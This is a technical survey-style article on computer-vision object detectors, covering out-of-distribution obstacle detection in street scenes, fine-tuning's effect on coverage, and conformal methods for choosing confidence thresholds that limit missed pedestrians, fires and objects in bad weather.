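The March 2026 study of street scenes, whose method is called SynOE-OD, paints objects from a list of 90, including animals, furniture and road debris, into driving images. The detector then learns them as one additional class, "OOD". It should draw a box marked unknown around a mannequin, whereas the detector of Wu and colleagues should draw no box.

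The test sets contain real obstacles in real road scenes. The table shows the average precision of a DINO detector, a DETR variant, trained with different shares of the painted images. The first three columns measure how well it finds unknown objects.

| Painted images used | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | Trained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 40.4 |
| A quarter | 46.4 | 26.1 | 29.9 | 40.0 |
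| All | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 38.7 |

Fine-tuning on a quarter of the painted images gives most of the gain and barely lowers performance on the trained classes. Using all of them lowers it by about two points overall. The drop is 0.9 points for pedestrians but 3.5 for bicycles, because bicycles are rare in the data and the generator painted over some of them.

The gain doesn't depend on having guessed the right objects. Twenty of the 90 names also occur in the test sets, and removing them lowered this detector's results by at most 1.5 points. Real obstacles carry no traces of an image generator, so the detector must have learned more than to spot generated patches. These results are better evidence about street scenes than the counts on OpenImages photographs, but they measure how many unknown objects the detector finds and marks as unknown, not how many it still labels "person".

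### Whether the car should see the mannequin at all

Training a detector to treat look-alikes as background conflicts with training it to notice unfamiliar objects. In one experiment, SynOE-OD left 2,741 painted objects unlabeled in the training images, so they counted as background. Average precision on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0 to 20.0, and from 29.3 to 20.1 for a text-prompted detector. A detector trained to ignore look-alikes is therefore a bad starting point for a system that also has to notice unfamiliar obstacles.

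Fine-tuning can make a detector miss objects outside the new classes even when nobody intends it. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, fine-tuned four detectors on narrow sets of classes and checked how many other objects each detector's 300 best boxes still covered. Coverage fell for all four. The largest drop was in OWLv2, a text-prompted detector, from 98% to 78%. Its average precision on the new classes rose from 64 to 80, so a developer checking only that score would have seen an improvement.

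Learning to treat unlabelled objects as background was a minor cause of the loss. When Bui and colleagues blocked that part of the training signal in two of the detectors, they recovered only 5% to 16% of the lost coverage. Their detectors were moving from broad training to a narrow task, whereas Wu and colleagues' detectors had already been trained on the same classes. The unintended loss is therefore probably smaller in Wu and colleagues' detectors, but the intended loss adds to it.

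Bui and colleagues also found a partial repair that takes little compute: averaging the weights, with a quarter from the original detector and three quarters from the fine-tuned one. This raised coverage in every case they tried and lowered average precision on the new classes by at most 2.5 points. Applied to a detector fine-tuned on look-alikes, it would probably bring back some of the false pedestrian detections too. If the car also detects solid objects by other means, such as LiDAR, its camera detector can ignore mannequins, and there is no reason to undo the fine-tuning.

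## Choosing a confidence threshold that limits missed objects

Recalibration, fine-tuning and fog can lower the scores of real pedestrians, so that an unchanged threshold discards them. Conformal methods set the threshold from the scores of labelled real objects, so that on average no more than a chosen share of new objects scores below it. In a November 2026 test on fire and smoke photographs, this kept misses to 5%, with false alarms on 1% to 3% of the other images. But the limit on misses holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. In one driving dataset, keeping misses to 20% at night required separate thresholds for night images and produced up to 117 false alarms per image.

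### A threshold ten times lower than the default

Holmes, Trager-Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging*, used a small YOLOv8 model to count dislocations, which are tiny crystal defects, in electron microscope images of the semiconductor gallium nitride. They counted 599 dislocations by hand in part of one image and compared several thresholds, including the software's default of 0.25:

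| Threshold | Found | Missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 544 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 560 | 39 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 574 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.025 | 576 | 23 | 19 |
| 0.015 | 577 | 22 | 25 |

They chose a confidence threshold of 0.025 and kept it for all their test images. The detector found 7,352 of the 7,451 dislocations and made 100 false detections. About half of these dislocations were in the image used to choose the threshold, but the detector still found 98.4% of those in the other images.

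The usual procedure, which picks the threshold with the best F1 score on validation images, would not have led to this value, because F1 was nearly flat from 0.05 to 0.7 and fell steeply below 0.025. Holmes and colleagues explain that little else in these images looks like a dislocation, so a low score usually means that the dislocation is faint, not that the detection is doubtful. In a street scene, a box scored 0.025 is much more likely to contain a reflection or a signpost.

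The chosen threshold of 0.025 was also better suited to counting dislocations than to finding each one. The detector made 595 detections, close to the true 599, partly because false detections made up for misses. At 0.05, it would have missed only two more dislocations and made four fewer false detections. A table like this one also doesn't guarantee a limit on how many objects the detector will miss in new images.

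### Setting the threshold from real objects

A user can limit misses to 10% with 99 labelled pedestrians that the detector was not trained on. Each pedestrian gets the score of its best matching detection, or zero if there is none, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these scores. If a new pedestrian is exchangeable with these 99, it scores below the threshold at most 10% of the time, by the same rank argument that underlies PLUM's limit on false alarms.

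With $n$ objects and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. For a target of 0.5%, 99 pedestrians are too few, because $k$ is zero and the system has to keep every detection. The scores don't need to be calibrated first, because a Platt map wouldn't change which detections pass.

The 10% miss rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that any single set can give a threshold whose miss rate exceeds the target. With 99 independent pedestrians, the true miss rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and it exceeds 10% for almost half of all calibration sets. With 999 pedestrians, the standard deviation is about 1 point. To be at least 95% sure of staying below 10% with only 99 pedestrians, a user would have to set the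 threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

Pedestrians in the same photograph are not independent, since fog or darkness affects all of them. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, therefore mainly treat the whole image as the unit. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be the share of objects in image $i$ that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$. Conformal risk control, the general method they build on, picks the highest threshold that satisfies

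$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\Bigr)\le\alpha .$$

The added 1 allows for the worst case, a new image in which the detector misses every object. With 99 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average share of objects missed per calibration image can be at most 9/99, or 9.1%.

This limits the average share of objects missed per image, which can differ a lot from the share missed across all objects. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and finds all nine in another, it has missed 10% of the pedestrians, but the average share missed per image is 50%.

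The definition of a miss matters too. Two of the losses that Andéol and colleagues propose only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects, so an image with two pedestrians and two boxes on shop windows would count as perfect. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated one of their COCO experiments with such a loss and a target of 2%. The measured shortfall was 2.0%, and the detector kept 11.5 boxes per image, where the average was about seven objects.

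### Fire alarms with a limit on misses

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the order-statistic rule to two publicly available detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, without changing their scores. The data were the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a collection of photographs with fire, smoke, both or neither. A fire alarm makes one decision per image, so each image needs a single score. The study compared three ways of computing it:

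- the highest confidence of any box
- a "noisy-OR" of the three most confident boxes, $1-\prod_j(1-c_j)$, which lets weak boxes add up (scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.61)
- the highest confidence among boxes that cover at least 0.1% of the image

At a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the highest confidence, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. To calibrate the thresholds, Sandireddy split the images in half at random 200 times, set the threshold on the fire and smoke images of one half, and measured the results on the other. These are the averages for the highest-confidence score:

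| Target for misses | YOLOv8n, missed | YOLOv8n, false alarms | YOLOv5s, missed | YOLOv5s, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

For the 5% target, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so no single value would have suited both. The noisy-OR gave slightly fewer false alarms at the same target, 1.9% and 1.2%. Ignoring small boxes raised false alarms to 19% and 22% at the 1% target, because some of the hardest images show only a small, distant fire, and without its box the threshold has to drop almost to zero.

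Even at 2.3%, a camera that checks one image a minute would raise about 33 false alarms a day if its images were like D-Fire's, many of which show things that resemble fire or smoke.

The limit applies to all fire and smoke images together. At the 5% target, both detectors caught over 99% of the images with both fire and smoke but only 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so these misses are a serious problem for an early warning system. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that a separate threshold for each group gives each group its own limit. A fire alarm could use one threshold for smoke boxes and another for fire boxes.

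No threshold can prevent some misses. In the four worst cases for YOLOv8n, the detector produced no box, even at a confidence of 0.001. Its most confident false alarms included a forest in fog and clouds over mountains, so a change in the weather could also alter the balance between misses and false alarms.

### Thresholds from familiar images under shift

The right confidence threshold can change a lot when images change. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, degraded COCO photographs of people in 17 ways and ran the same YOLOv10 detector on the clean and degraded versions. The threshold with the best F1 score fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on pixelated ones. A threshold chosen to limit misses on clean images therefore can't be relied on to do so on pixelated ones.

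The self-aware detector of Oksuz and colleagues was an earlier attempt to prepare for such changes. It can reject a whole image when its three most confident detections are too uncertain on average. Setting the cut-off requires examples of images to reject. The validation set had none, so Oksuz and colleagues made some by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. On the test images, this cut-off separated images with and without known objects better than one that accepted 95% of familiar images. Rejecting an image doesn't prevent misses by itself, because every pedestrian in it is missed unless another sensor or a driver takes over.

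For the images it accepts, the self-aware detector uses one threshold per class, chosen to minimise LRP on validation images. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) found that the best threshold differs widely between classes. It also differs between detectors. Across COCO, LRP was lowest at a threshold of around 0.30 for the one-stage detector ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. But LRP weighs misses against false alarms and inaccurate boxes, so minimising it doesn't limit misses, and the thresholds are chosen using only in-distribution images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites the result for a Faster R-CNN trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, which missed 58% of the objects even though only 13% of its detections were wrong.

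### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* keeps a COCO-trained YOLOv8x unchanged and applies conformal risk control separately to each weather condition. An object counts as missed unless a detection of the right broad class (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. If a new foggy image is exchangeable with the foggy calibration images, the expected share of missed objects is at most the target.

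The main test used DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. The target was to miss at most 20% of objects. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the miss rates were 18.8% to 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four, the miss rate in fog was 25.1%, and it exceeded the target in 98% of 200 random splits.

On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back to the target, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of these, so the guarantee holds at night but is not usable for braking.

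A likely reason for the many false boxes is that the detector doesn't find 11% to 18% of the objects at any score. If 15% are already lost, a target of missing at most 20% lets the threshold remove only another 5%, so it has to drop to scores where most boxes are false. No threshold can meet a target below the share that the detector never finds.

The study therefore proposes letting the user choose the price. The setting $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability $p$ of being real, keeping it costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. It is worth keeping when

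$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 9.1% for $\lambda=10$. A set of decision trees, trained on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images, estimates $p$ from the detector's outputs for each box. These probabilities were well calibrated on other BDD100K images, but in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut were real. The rule was thus too strict there and discarded some boxes worth keeping.

For a given $\lambda$, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the total cost by no more than 3% compared with a single threshold. Separate thresholds are needed to keep the miss rate steady, but they help little if the only goal is to minimize total cost. Minimizing total cost does not limit misses, and combining $\lambda$ with such a limit is still only planned.

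### Labelled recordings and a way to recognise the condition

Each condition needs its own labelled images, and video frames from a single drive in the rain are a poor substitute for several drives. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied this for LiDAR detectors, with a limit on wrong detections instead of misses. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below $\alpha$, even without a single error in the data, one needs at least

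$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent recordings. That is 29 for a limit of 10% and 299 for 1%. The validation set of nuScenes, a large driving dataset, has only 24 daytime recordings in rain. Conformal risk control can set a threshold with fewer, because its limit is only an average.

Patel and Jung also applied a threshold chosen in clear weather to rain. The average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9% to 17%, above the limit of 10%, while the AUROC for separating correct from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A good AUROC in rain therefore doesn't show that the old threshold still works. The increase in wrong detections is uncertain because the analysis treats frames as independent. When counted by recording, there were too few data to tell whether the increase was real.

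The system also has to select the right threshold for the weather. In the weather study, attempts to identify the weather from the camera image failed to distinguish fog from other conditions. If a detector misses 20% of objects in foggy images with the fog threshold and 30% with the clear-weather threshold, mistaking one foggy image in ten for a clear one raises the average miss rate in fog to 21%.

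Becker and colleagues choose a threshold without needing to know the image's condition. They train a small network, called a monitor, that uses the detector's internal features for one unlabelled image to predict how recall, precision and false alarms would vary with the threshold under similar conditions. Thresholds chosen this way gave an average F1 score of 0.660 across clean and degraded images, compared with 0.641 for the clean-image threshold. Using the best validation threshold for each image's true condition also gave 0.660. However, the test used the same 17 kinds of artificial degradation as the monitor's training, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on missed objects.

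When the condition is uncertain, a system can use the lowest of the thresholds for the likely conditions. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the limit still holds for each of those conditions, but there are more false alarms. For a group with no calibration data, *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* uses the most permissive setting, which for a detector means keeping every box.
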